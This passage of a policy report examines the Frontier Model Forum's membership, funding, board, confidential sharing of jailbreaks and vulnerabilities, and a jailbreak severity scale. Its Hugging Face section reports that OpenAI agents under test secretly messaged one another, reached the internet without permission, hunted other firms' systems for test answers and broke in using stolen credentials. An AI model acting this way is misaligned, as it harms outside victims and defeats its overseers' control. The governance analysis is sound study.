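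It is less clear whether Meta still belongs. The Forum's annual report for 2024–25 listed a Meta director on its board. But in November 2026, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* included praise from executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and none from Meta. The Forum's home page that month named only the four founders, but it is a poor guide to membership because it also left out Amazon, which had just said it looked forward to "continued collaboration". A company can be missing from a press release for many mundane reasons, such as slow legal approval. Since there has been no announcement that Meta has left, it is probably still a member.

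### Who is outside?

In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five major frontier labs in the United States: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. All except xAI belong to the Forum, which also includes Amazon and Meta.

xAI had only just started when the Forum began, and Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* noted its absence even then. It does not refuse all outside scrutiny. The Tom's Hardware article reported that xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release. The company may have failed the Forum's criteria, or seen no point in applying. Either way, if the Forum's work makes strict American rules less likely, xAI benefits without paying for it. That makes xAI the nearest thing the Forum has to a free rider, although its cooperation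 with government testers counts in its favour.

The Forum has no Chinese members. Alibaba is outside it, though the commentator Zvi listed the company's Qwen4 Max beside two new Google models in the November 2026 newsletter *AI #195*. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are also Chinese, and the French company Mistral are not members either. For some of their models, all four companies have published the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

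Some Chinese developers might meet the Forum's capability test, since its definition lets a developer trail the leaders by most of a year. Politics would be a bigger obstacle, because members share information about attacks on their models and American companies are unlikely to want to give it to a Chinese competitor. It would also be odd to call Chinese developers free riders in the same sense as xAI, because Chinese law governs most of what they do, regardless of what Congress does.

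The Forum's coverage is nearly complete for dangers from the most capable models of the day, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong. But it misses many of the developers that matter for dangers from somewhat weaker models with poor safeguards. Its entry criteria add to the problem, because a company with a bad safety record cannot join until the record improves, whereas INPO admitted every operator and then graded them.

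### What do the members pay?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. The tax return on Siviq, labeled fiscal 2023, covers July 2023 to June 2024, which is probably the same period as the report's fiscal 2024. It shows $2 million in membership dues and $1,096 in other revenue.

These totals fit a flat fee of $500,000 a company. Four members would have paid $2 million, and six would have paid $3 million. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. The fee is inferred from these figures, not taken from a published price list, but if it is right, no member supplies more than a sixth of the budget. Each company therefore has less financial power over the Forum than if one or two members paid for nearly everything, though the Forum would still lose a sixth of its income if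 a member left.

Half a million dollars a year is very little for companies of this size, so even a small benefit is enough for members to think the Forum worth keeping. It could outlast the threat of regulation simply because nobody bothers to cancel the payment. Continued payment will therefore be weak evidence of how seriously members take the work.

The three-year commitment gives the Forum some protection against a sudden collapse like the NAI's. If it ran from the day each company joined, the founders' commitments ended in July 2026, and Amazon's and Meta's will end in May 2027. The membership page does not mention any commitment after that.

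The Forum spent about $1.03 million in its first year. Pay, including payroll taxes and benefits, came to $402,000, legal fees to $202,000 and advertising to $165,000. Travel cost $74,000, and conferences and meetings cost less than $4,000. The Forum was hiring its first staff and writing its basic policies that year, so legal and administrative costs were a large share of spending. It ended the year with net assets of $975,000, about half of which was the unpaid $500,000.

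The annual report divides spending into broader categories. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, the Forum spent 55% to 61% of its money on programmes, 35% to 42% on administration, and 3% or 4% on what it calls development. Programmes include the published guidance and the working groups. In the tax return, development means recruiting members and setting the terms of membership. If the Forum had spent exactly what it took in during fiscal 2025, at most about $1.8 million would have gone to programmes.

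### Is $3 million too little?

In its latest published year, INPO had about 40 times as much money as the Forum. The figures below come from the Forum's documents and the tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*.

| | Frontier Model Forum | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Latest annual revenue | $3.0 million (fiscal 2025) | $118.4 million (2024) |
| Previous year's revenue | $2.0 million (fiscal 2024) | $109.4 million (2023) |
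| Spending | $1.0 million (July 2023 to June 2024) | $113.1 million (2024) |
| Salaries as a share of that spending | 36% | 60% |
| Net assets | $1.0 million (June 2024) | $78.9 million (December 2024) |

INPO paid its president $2.5 million in 2023, nearly as much as the Forum's entire revenue in fiscal 2025. But the two bodies do such different work that the ratio of 40 to 1 is weak evidence of which is better funded for its task. Inspecting every nuclear site in the country takes far more people than writing guidance and running meetings.

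The Forum's accounts also leave out much of what its work costs. Member companies pay the salaries of their engineers who help write technical reports, and each developer pays for the tests it runs on its own models. INPO borrows staff from its members too, but it has a large permanent workforce, so more of the cost appears in its own accounts.

The United States has about 94 operating reactors, so INPO's revenue is roughly $1.25 million per reactor. If the Forum spent that much each year on inspecting each of its six members, it would need about $7.5 million, two and a half times its present income. Inspecting an AI company might cost much more or much less than that, but the calculation suggests that the Forum could not afford serious inspections on its current budget and that its members, six of the world's richest technology companies, could easily pay for them.

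INPO's income has also been steady. It was $114.6 million in 2013 and never fell below $103 million in the years to 2024. That is a decline after inflation, but a much smaller one than the privacy bodies experienced. The Forum has published only two years of revenue, and the increase between them probably reflects Amazon and Meta joining rather than larger payments from the founders.

### The AI Safety Fund

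The AI Safety Fund is a separate pool of about $12 million for research grants. The Forum's four founders supplied part of the money when the fund began in late 2023. The rest came from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The annual report does not list Amazon or Meta as donors.

Counting the Fund's money as part of the Forum's budget would make the Forum look several times larger than it is. The Forum's first tax return shows no donations received and no grants paid, so the money did not pass through its accounts that year. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed the Fund at that time.

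The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, dealing with dangerous capabilities, and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In November 2025 a second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects including cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One grantee, Nemesys Insights, assembled about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help with a bacterial attack. It had not published them by the time of the annual report because they first had to be checked for safe release.

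The Forum took over the Fund after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. This looks like an accident rather than an attempt by the companies to gain control, but it removed a layer of separation, because researchers who develop tests for frontier models now apply to a body whose board represents the companies that make those models. A researcher who finds something embarrassing about one member's model may wonder whether the finding will affect the next grant. No evidence has appeared that the Forum has steered grants in this way, and both projects that the annual report describes in detail produced tests that companies might well find uncomfortable.

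The Fund is also running out of money. The two rounds came to $9.2 million, and the Forum and the Fund had allocated more than $10 million, according to the executive director's letter in the annual report. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. Unless the donors give more, this part of the Forum's work will shrink.

### Who sits on the board?

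Each member company appoints one director. The annual report for 2024–25 lists six:

| Member | Director | Job at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
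| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Judging by their titles, four of the six work in policy or public affairs. Crampton's job is closer to deciding how her company builds and releases AI, and Foster's role is unclear from her title. None of the six is a chief executive or a head of research or security. In the Forum's first year, its directors each spent about an hour a week on it, according to the tax return.

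INPO's directors also come from its member companies, but they hold more senior jobs there. The board members on its 2024 return include Lynn Good and Patti Poppe, who at the time ran the utilities Duke Energy and PG&E. A chief executive can order their company to do what they agreed to at an INPO meeting, while a head of policy usually has to persuade someone else, who may be busy launching a product. This difference matters most when a decision would cost the company money.

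The directors' job titles are weak evidence of the members' motives, because large companies routinely put policy staff in charge of relations with outside bodies, whatever those bodies do. The members may have chosen these directors because they see the Forum mainly as a way to deal with governments, which would fit the view that the founders wanted to shape regulation.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) now polices American brokers. Its by-laws require public governors, who have no significant ties to the securities industry, to outnumber industry governors. The Forum has no equivalent rule. Its first tax return describes four of its five voting directors as independent, but on that form the word mainly means that the Forum does not employ them or do substantial business with them, so an OpenAI employee can count as independent.

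The founders planned to give outsiders a role. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised on its *Our purpose* page that an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" would help guide its strategy and priorities. In 2024 the Forum still said that a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence from the same page, and its 2024–25 annual report does not mention an advisory board. The Forum may have set one up without writing about it, but a board that few people have heard of could do little to reassure the public.

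Outsiders take part in the workstreams and can comment on the jailbreak framework, but they have no vote. The Forum says it will review their comments "in consultation with our members".

### Should insiders run it?

An obvious objection is that the directors' employers make money by releasing the models that the Forum's guidance covers. The Forum's May 2025 brief on biological skills, for example, described an emerging industry consensus on where to set the threshold for further precautions. A company that sets the threshold too low may have to delay its product. If all six companies would save money with a higher threshold, none of their directors has a commercial reason to oppose raising it.

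The Forum's conflict-of-interest policy does not solve this problem. Directors must confirm every year that they have read and will follow it, and some people must disclose their finances and family ties. These rules could catch a director who awarded a contract to a relative, but they do not treat loyalty to an employer as a conflict, because the directors are there to represent their employers. According to the tax return, the Forum also had no whistleblower policy in its first year and did not have its accounts independently audited. Many new organisations lack these safeguards, and the Forum may have added them since.

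The case for relying on insiders is that only a developer's own staff can see its unreleased models, its records of attempted misuse and the places where its safeguards have failed. The Forum presents its members' technical and operational expertise as the basis of its work. The jailbreak framework is a reasonable example of what this expertise can produce. Sarah Heck of Anthropic thanked security experts from across the member companies for developing it, and a panel of professors would have struggled to write it without them.

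This is a good argument for having insiders in the working groups, but a weaker one for giving them every seat on the board. Engineers and security specialists have the rarest knowledge, and most of the directors are neither. Directors set priorities, approve budgets and oversee the executive director. A retired regulator or a scientist from outside the industry could do that without seeing a model before its release.

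A better reason for caution about outside directors is that the companies, which joined voluntarily, might disclose less if people they did not choose could decide what happened to the information. INPO's defenders made the same argument for secrecy, and it is hard to dismiss entirely. But outside directors could vote on strategy and on whether to publish a report without seeing the details of attacks and weaknesses, which the staff could keep confidential.

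Rivalry between the members also gives some protection, because Microsoft's director, for example, has good reason to object to a rule that would favour Amazon. This protection is strongest when a rule would help some companies and hurt others, and it fails when they would all prefer a weaker rule. The six companies on the board are also not fully separate, since Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

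INPO also had an industry board, but its president still told Philadelphia Electric's directors that their senior managers were at fault. A body with an industry board can therefore criticise its members if the board lets staff do so. INPO's directors had a strong reason to allow this because they believed one badly run plant could ruin them all. If the Forum's directors don't believe that one member's model could do the same to them, adding two or three outsiders to the board would probably do more for the Forum's independence than any change to the conflict-of-interest policy.

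## What safety information do the Forum's members share, and with whom?

Only the companies that control the Forum's board can use its private channel for warnings about frontier models. The Forum reports that these warnings have made members' models safer. It has not published how many warnings the companies exchange or what they changed in response, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

### The agreement of March 2025

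According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the Forum's founding mandate was to set up a trusted channel between industry, civil society and government. The Forum took 20 months to reach an agreement among its own members. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year of that time working out what rival companies could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the Forum practised on material that members were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

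The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, lists the kinds of information that members can share:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which somebody plants material in a model's training data to change how it behaves.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and what signs it leaves.
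- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

A company that receives such information may use it for nine purposes, all of which must serve safety or security. The purposes, listed in the Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), include testing models, strengthening safeguards and fixing the company's own systems. This limit may be hard to apply. For example, a member is allowed to use what it learns to create training data that closes a safety gap, but better training data can also improve a product.

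The agreement does not cover everyday problems such as biased answers, and it doesn't oblige anyone to share anything. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A member that finds a serious flaw in its own model can therefore withhold that information without breaking the agreement.

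Governments, academics and non-member companies do not receive the information. Meserole pointed out that many developers have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government, so officials may hear of a danger that way. But xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers have no other way to get the Forum's warnings, even though a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's.

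### What the Forum has reported since

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum confirmed that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used it to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security whose answers could help either a researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and to open further channels with governments where needed.

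The May brief called the first year's results "promising" and said the agreement had led to concrete improvements at member firms. At that point, the Forum was still working towards including other companies and exploring what it could share with governments.

The Forum does not say in the announcement, the update or the brief how many vulnerabilities members have shared, how many companies have sent one, or how long the others took to respond. Nor does it describe any change to a particular model. In his testimony, Meserole urged those who run such channels to "focus on signal rather than volume". That is sensible advice, because a flood of trivial warnings could hide a serious one, but the Forum could follow it and still publish figures by counting only the warnings that led a company to fix something.

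The channel's best-documented use in the press is partly commercial. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. US officials have estimated that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

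Meserole argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. He is probably right, but the companies would have good reason to share information about distillation even if nobody were worried about safety. Because they benefit privately from sharing it, the channel could stay open long after the threat of regulation has passed. Such sharing is weaker evidence of whether members disclose their own failures, because a member loses nothing by warning the others about a Chinese competitor but could lose customers by admitting that its own safeguards have failed.

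### Should sharing stay separate from reporting?

In much of the May brief, the Forum argues for keeping information sharing separate from incident reporting. It defines sharing as a continuing exchange in which companies learn from one another. Reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, and the law usually requires it. The Forum leaves reporting to others. In its slides for a government workshop two days after the brief, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum says it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

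The Forum worries that companies will share less with one another if sharing creates a duty to tell a regulator. It would prefer companies to share near misses and early warning signs voluntarily. For mandatory reports, it recommends precise definitions, written with input from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that leave time for analysis.

These recommendations would suit the Forum's members, who would have less to report and more time to report it. They may still be good advice, because if the law made companies report every odd test result, officials might miss the few that mattered.

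The nuclear industry's experience supports only part of the argument. Nuclear operators had to file public incident reports with their regulator, but they still privately shared more candid accounts with INPO. So a reporting duty can coexist with a private channel, at least if the channel's documents stay confidential.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first. Developers have rated jailbreaks using different methods, so one might call a jailbreak critical that another calls minor. In November 2026 the Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats, a common severity scale for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

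Assessors give each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four components. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes what the lowest and highest scores mean:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing models or tools don't already offer. | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target. | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack. |
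| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout. | A novice can use it with little effort, and the model does most of the work. |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing power or special access. | Anyone can look it up. |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other scores, so a jailbreak that anyone can use will not rate highly if it offers attackers nothing new. A zero means that a company's ordinary policies and security procedures should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

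The scale resembles an early draft that Anthropic developed with partners in its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, and published in July. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic's draft was the basis for the Forum's. If it was, the Forum did something useful by turning one member's method into a standard that executives from four other members publicly supported.

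It is too early to rely on the framework, which is still open for public comment. The Frontier Model Forum has not yet tested whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, or whether those ratings match real differences in risk.

The scale's baseline also changes over time. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain in 2026 might score 0 by 2028 if attackers could get the same help from a freely available model with no safeguards. That makes sense for a security team choosing what to fix, because fixing the jailbreak would no longer achieve much. But falling scores would not show that members or the public had become safer. Researchers measuring the Forum's effect over time would also need a fixed scale.

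### Nuclear operators and terrorist videos

INPO's system for sharing operating events goes further than the Forum's, because INPO also inspects the plants and can see whether they have acted on the lessons it shares. The Forum has not described a similar way to check whether a member acted on a warning.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a closer precedent from the technology industry. In June 2017 the leaders of the European Union's member states said they expected internet companies to set up an industry forum against terrorist content, and that legislation could follow if necessary. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced GIFCT within days. The Frontier Model Forum began in much the same way six years later.

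GIFCT's main tool is a shared hash database, which its founders had announced in December 2016. When one company finds a terrorist video or image, its software calculates a hash, a short code that serves as the file's digital fingerprint, and adds the hash but not the file to the database. Other members can compare new uploads with the hashes. If they find a match, each decides under its own rules whether to remove the post.

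In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook, and copies spread faster than the companies could remove them. Under pressure from governments to do more, the companies announced that September that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own staff. In 2020 it appointed Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, to run it. Technology companies kept control of its operating board, while officials and people from civil society joined an advisory committee. GIFCT was therefore only partly independent, but it gave outsiders a formal role. The Frontier Model Forum has promised such a role but has not announced one.

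Human rights groups have long criticised GIFCT because outsiders cannot inspect the database. If one company wrongly labels a video as terrorist propaganda, several others may remove it too, and the person who posted it may never learn why. The video might be a journalist's report or evidence of a war crime. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" because a few companies can decide together, out of public view, what most people can see online.

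GIFCT responded in part by publishing more. In its first transparency report, in 2019, it counted more than 200,000 fingerprints and divided them by type of content. It also commissioned an outside assessment of its effect on human rights, published in 2021. Critics still could not examine individual entries, but they knew roughly how large the database was and what it contained, which is more than anyone outside the Frontier Model Forum knows about its channel.

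The risk of secrecy at GIFCT is that members share too much and innocent users lose their posts. At the Forum, the risk is that members share too little, which is harder to notice because nobody outside knows which warnings a company held back.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and some searched other companies' computers for the answers. The incident is a useful case for judging the Forum because it involved a member's model, a dangerous ability and a victim outside the membership.

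Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The others come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or published what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. |
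| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff began investigating an outage that agents had caused. They did not grasp that agents were working together. |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtained Hugging Face users' credentials and broke into the company's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in. It did not know whose agent it was. |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the break-in. |
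| 21 July | OpenAI publicly took responsibility. |
| Late July | Hugging Face published a technical account. |
| Early August | Two OpenAI employees presented findings at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, published an independent investigation. |

The Forum's agreement could have covered much of this. Its capabilities of concern include both cyberattacks and autonomy, and in late May the team saw the kind of early warning sign that the Forum wants companies to share. But a company cannot warn others about something it has not understood. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Voluntary sharing does little to solve that problem, but an outside inspector might have asked what the messages meant.

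OpenAI told the public within about a day of understanding what had happened, so a private warning would have given the other members little extra time. They could have gained more from receiving technical details during the five weeks before the full report.

Hugging Face could not have received a warning through the Forum because it isn't a member. It reported the break-in to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It also tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a freely available model (Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*).

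No public source found so far shows that the Frontier Model Forum had a role in any of this. On 10 September, its list of publications had only one entry dated after the break-in became public, a brief on AI agents and biological tools. The jailbreak scale that followed in November would not have applied, because OpenAI had itself reduced the models' safeguards for the test and nobody had used a jailbreak to bypass them.

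The Forum's channel is confidential, so members could have exchanged detailed warnings from 20 July onwards without leaving any public trace. They had reason to, since Anthropic and Meta reported similar breaches that summer.

Other companies did organise in public. On 27 July Nvidia and dozens of others announced an alliance to develop and share open AI tools for defending computer systems. Microsoft joined, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes the alliance as part of a campaign for open models, which many of the same companies had urged the US government not to ban. Joining it therefore did not imply a lack of confidence in the Forum.

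### How much needs to stay secret?

The Forum has a stronger case for secrecy than INPO had for some of its reports, because a working jailbreak can help an attacker the day it is published, while a nuclear engineer's account of a mistake may just embarrass people. The Forum has experts review all its cyber material before publication for this reason, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

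Confidentiality may also lead companies to share information they would otherwise keep to themselves. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers show safety work to other developers even when they would not approve full publication.

OpenAI did tell the public about the Hugging Face break-in, including embarrassing details of how its agents had escaped and how its staff had overlooked the signs. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. It did not publish what its team saw in May until the harm in July forced it to investigate. If the agents had never reached an outside company, the public might never have heard about them. A private channel could be most valuable for near misses like that,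 but those are also the cases in which outsiders are least able to tell whether anyone is using it.

Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they voluntarily give to government agencies might become public. In a court fight over public disclosure, INPO warned that it would stop giving its reports to the regulator if they became public. The Forum's members could make the same threat, but it would be weaker because the Forum does not yet share this information with a regulator.

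None of these arguments justifies withholding the totals. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent in a year, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took, without describing a jailbreak. With only six members, a breakdown by company might make them less frank, but a combined figure would reveal little about any one of them. A company could inflate the total with trivial warnings, so it would be better to count only those above a certain rating on the Forum's new scale.

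Totals alone would not show whether a member had held back something important. Someone independent would need to compare the company's internal records with what it had sent to the other members. An auditor could do this under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the conclusion. Members would have to give the auditor records that they now show nobody outside the company, and that the March 2025 agreement does not require them to share even with one another.

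## Can the Forum make a member do anything?

The Frontier Model Forum has published no rule that would let it punish a member. Its documents don't describe any audits of members, complaints procedure, fines or way to expel a company. Members seem to be bound only by their promises to fund the Forum for three years and to use its warnings solely for safety and security.

When an industry body has little power over its members, outsiders can enforce its rules, as American cinemas, shops and console makers did for film and video-game ratings. Nobody yet does this for the Forum, and antitrust law limits how far AI companies can enforce rules against one another.

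### What the Forum's documents provide

The Frontier Model Forum's closest thing to safety rules is the set of entry criteria on its membership page. An applicant must provide evidence of its safety reviews, but the page does not specify who examines the evidence or whether anyone checks again after the company joins. A member that withdrew its published safety guidelines would no longer meet the criteria, but the page gives no procedure for that case.

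In describing its governance, the Frontier Model Forum mentions an executive director and a board of members' representatives, but no disciplinary committee. The list of publications on its website includes neither by-laws nor the charter it promised at its launch. These documents may let the board remove a member, as the by-laws of many associations do, but outsiders cannot tell whether the board has ever considered removing one.

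Expulsion would be a mild punishment anyway. The expelled company would lose the Forum's warnings and its place in the working groups, but it would save its annual fee and could go on selling its models. The other five members would lose that company's warnings and fee, so expulsion might hurt them as much as the company.

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, calls the Forum a "proto-SRO". An SRO, or self-regulatory organization, is a private body that regulates its members under powers recognised by statute, while a government agency supervises it. FINRA, for example, can fine brokers or bar them from the trade. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) lists what the Forum would need to become an SRO: statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

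### What do the reports on safety frameworks ask for?

In April 2025 the Forum began a series of technical reports on frontier safety frameworks. It wrote that companies agreed on the outline of a framework but still varied significantly in how they carried it out. It wanted the series to inform people about current practice and support the development of standards.

A typical framework has two thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The developer first asks whether a model has an ability, such as doctoral-level skill in biology, that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. If not, the developer may have to pause. The Forum compares the thresholds its members have chosen but doesn't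 set them.

The series gives more detailed advice on checking a developer's tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from August 2025, describes three jobs for outside assessors:

- They can check the developer's own work. If a model narrowly stayed below a danger threshold, they might rerun the test. They might also ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbes.
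- They can test the model with methods of their own, including attempts to get around its safeguards.
- They can supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

The Forum also warns assessors about bad arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A company that followed all this advice would probably catch more of its own mistakes. But the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate" and lets the developer decide its timing and depth. It presents the report as an account of what members do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards". It similarly calls its report on capability tests a "field-wide perspective".

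The Forum had a reason to be modest about enforcement, because technical standards for testing frontier models did not exist in 2025. Punishing a company for failing a test would be hard to justify when experts disagree about what the test measures.

The June 2025 report also discusses whether a company should keep to a fixed level of safety if its competitors do not, a question that became urgent eight months later. The Forum saw problems with both approaches. A fixed standard is clear, but it could hold back a careful company while others go ahead, and it might be "unsustainable" without standards for the whole industry. The alternative is to judge each model by the risk it adds to what is already available, but many small increases can add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

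OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all written clauses about competitors into their frameworks. OpenAI's lets it weaken a safeguard if another company has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The Forum called for more consistent practice across the industry but did not tell its members which approach to take.

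### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise.

The main reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused and others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to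 avoid slowing development*.

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
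- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but safety had gained little attention at the federal level.
- One company might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels would require. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that its highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible".

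Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the day of the change, an Anthropic insider said the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones.

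Under the new policy, Anthropic will still hold back a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if others did less, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if others do more.

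Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguard, and it promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to think it better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. The commentator Zvi was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up hard barriers to releasing a model and relying on arguments that it judged reasonable itself.

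Both views have merit. An unkept pledge would have misled people, but a public pledge made it embarrassing to release an unsafe model, and a risk report is unlikely to embarrass the company as much. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a set capability level. The collective action problem therefore explains why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, but not why it replaced the pledge with so few commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do.

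The Forum has no public response to Anthropic's announcement on record. A 10 September 2026 copy of its publications list includes a brief on adversarial distillation dated the day before the announcement, but nothing on the announcement. Members may have discussed it privately.

Anthropic had probably not broken any Forum rule. The entry criteria require only that a safety review can delay a release, and the new policy still allows for delays. In its June 2025 report, the Forum had also described Anthropic's earlier escape clause without objecting to it. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July and still includes the appendix on competitors.

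The episode is still a fair test of the Forum, because Anthropic said it could not act alone, and most of the competitors it had in mind are members. If the Forum could have held all six members to the same pledge, Anthropic's argument would have been much weaker. Anthropic could still have pointed to xAI and the Chinese developers, which would have remained outside the Forum.

### How cinemas and shops enforced ratings

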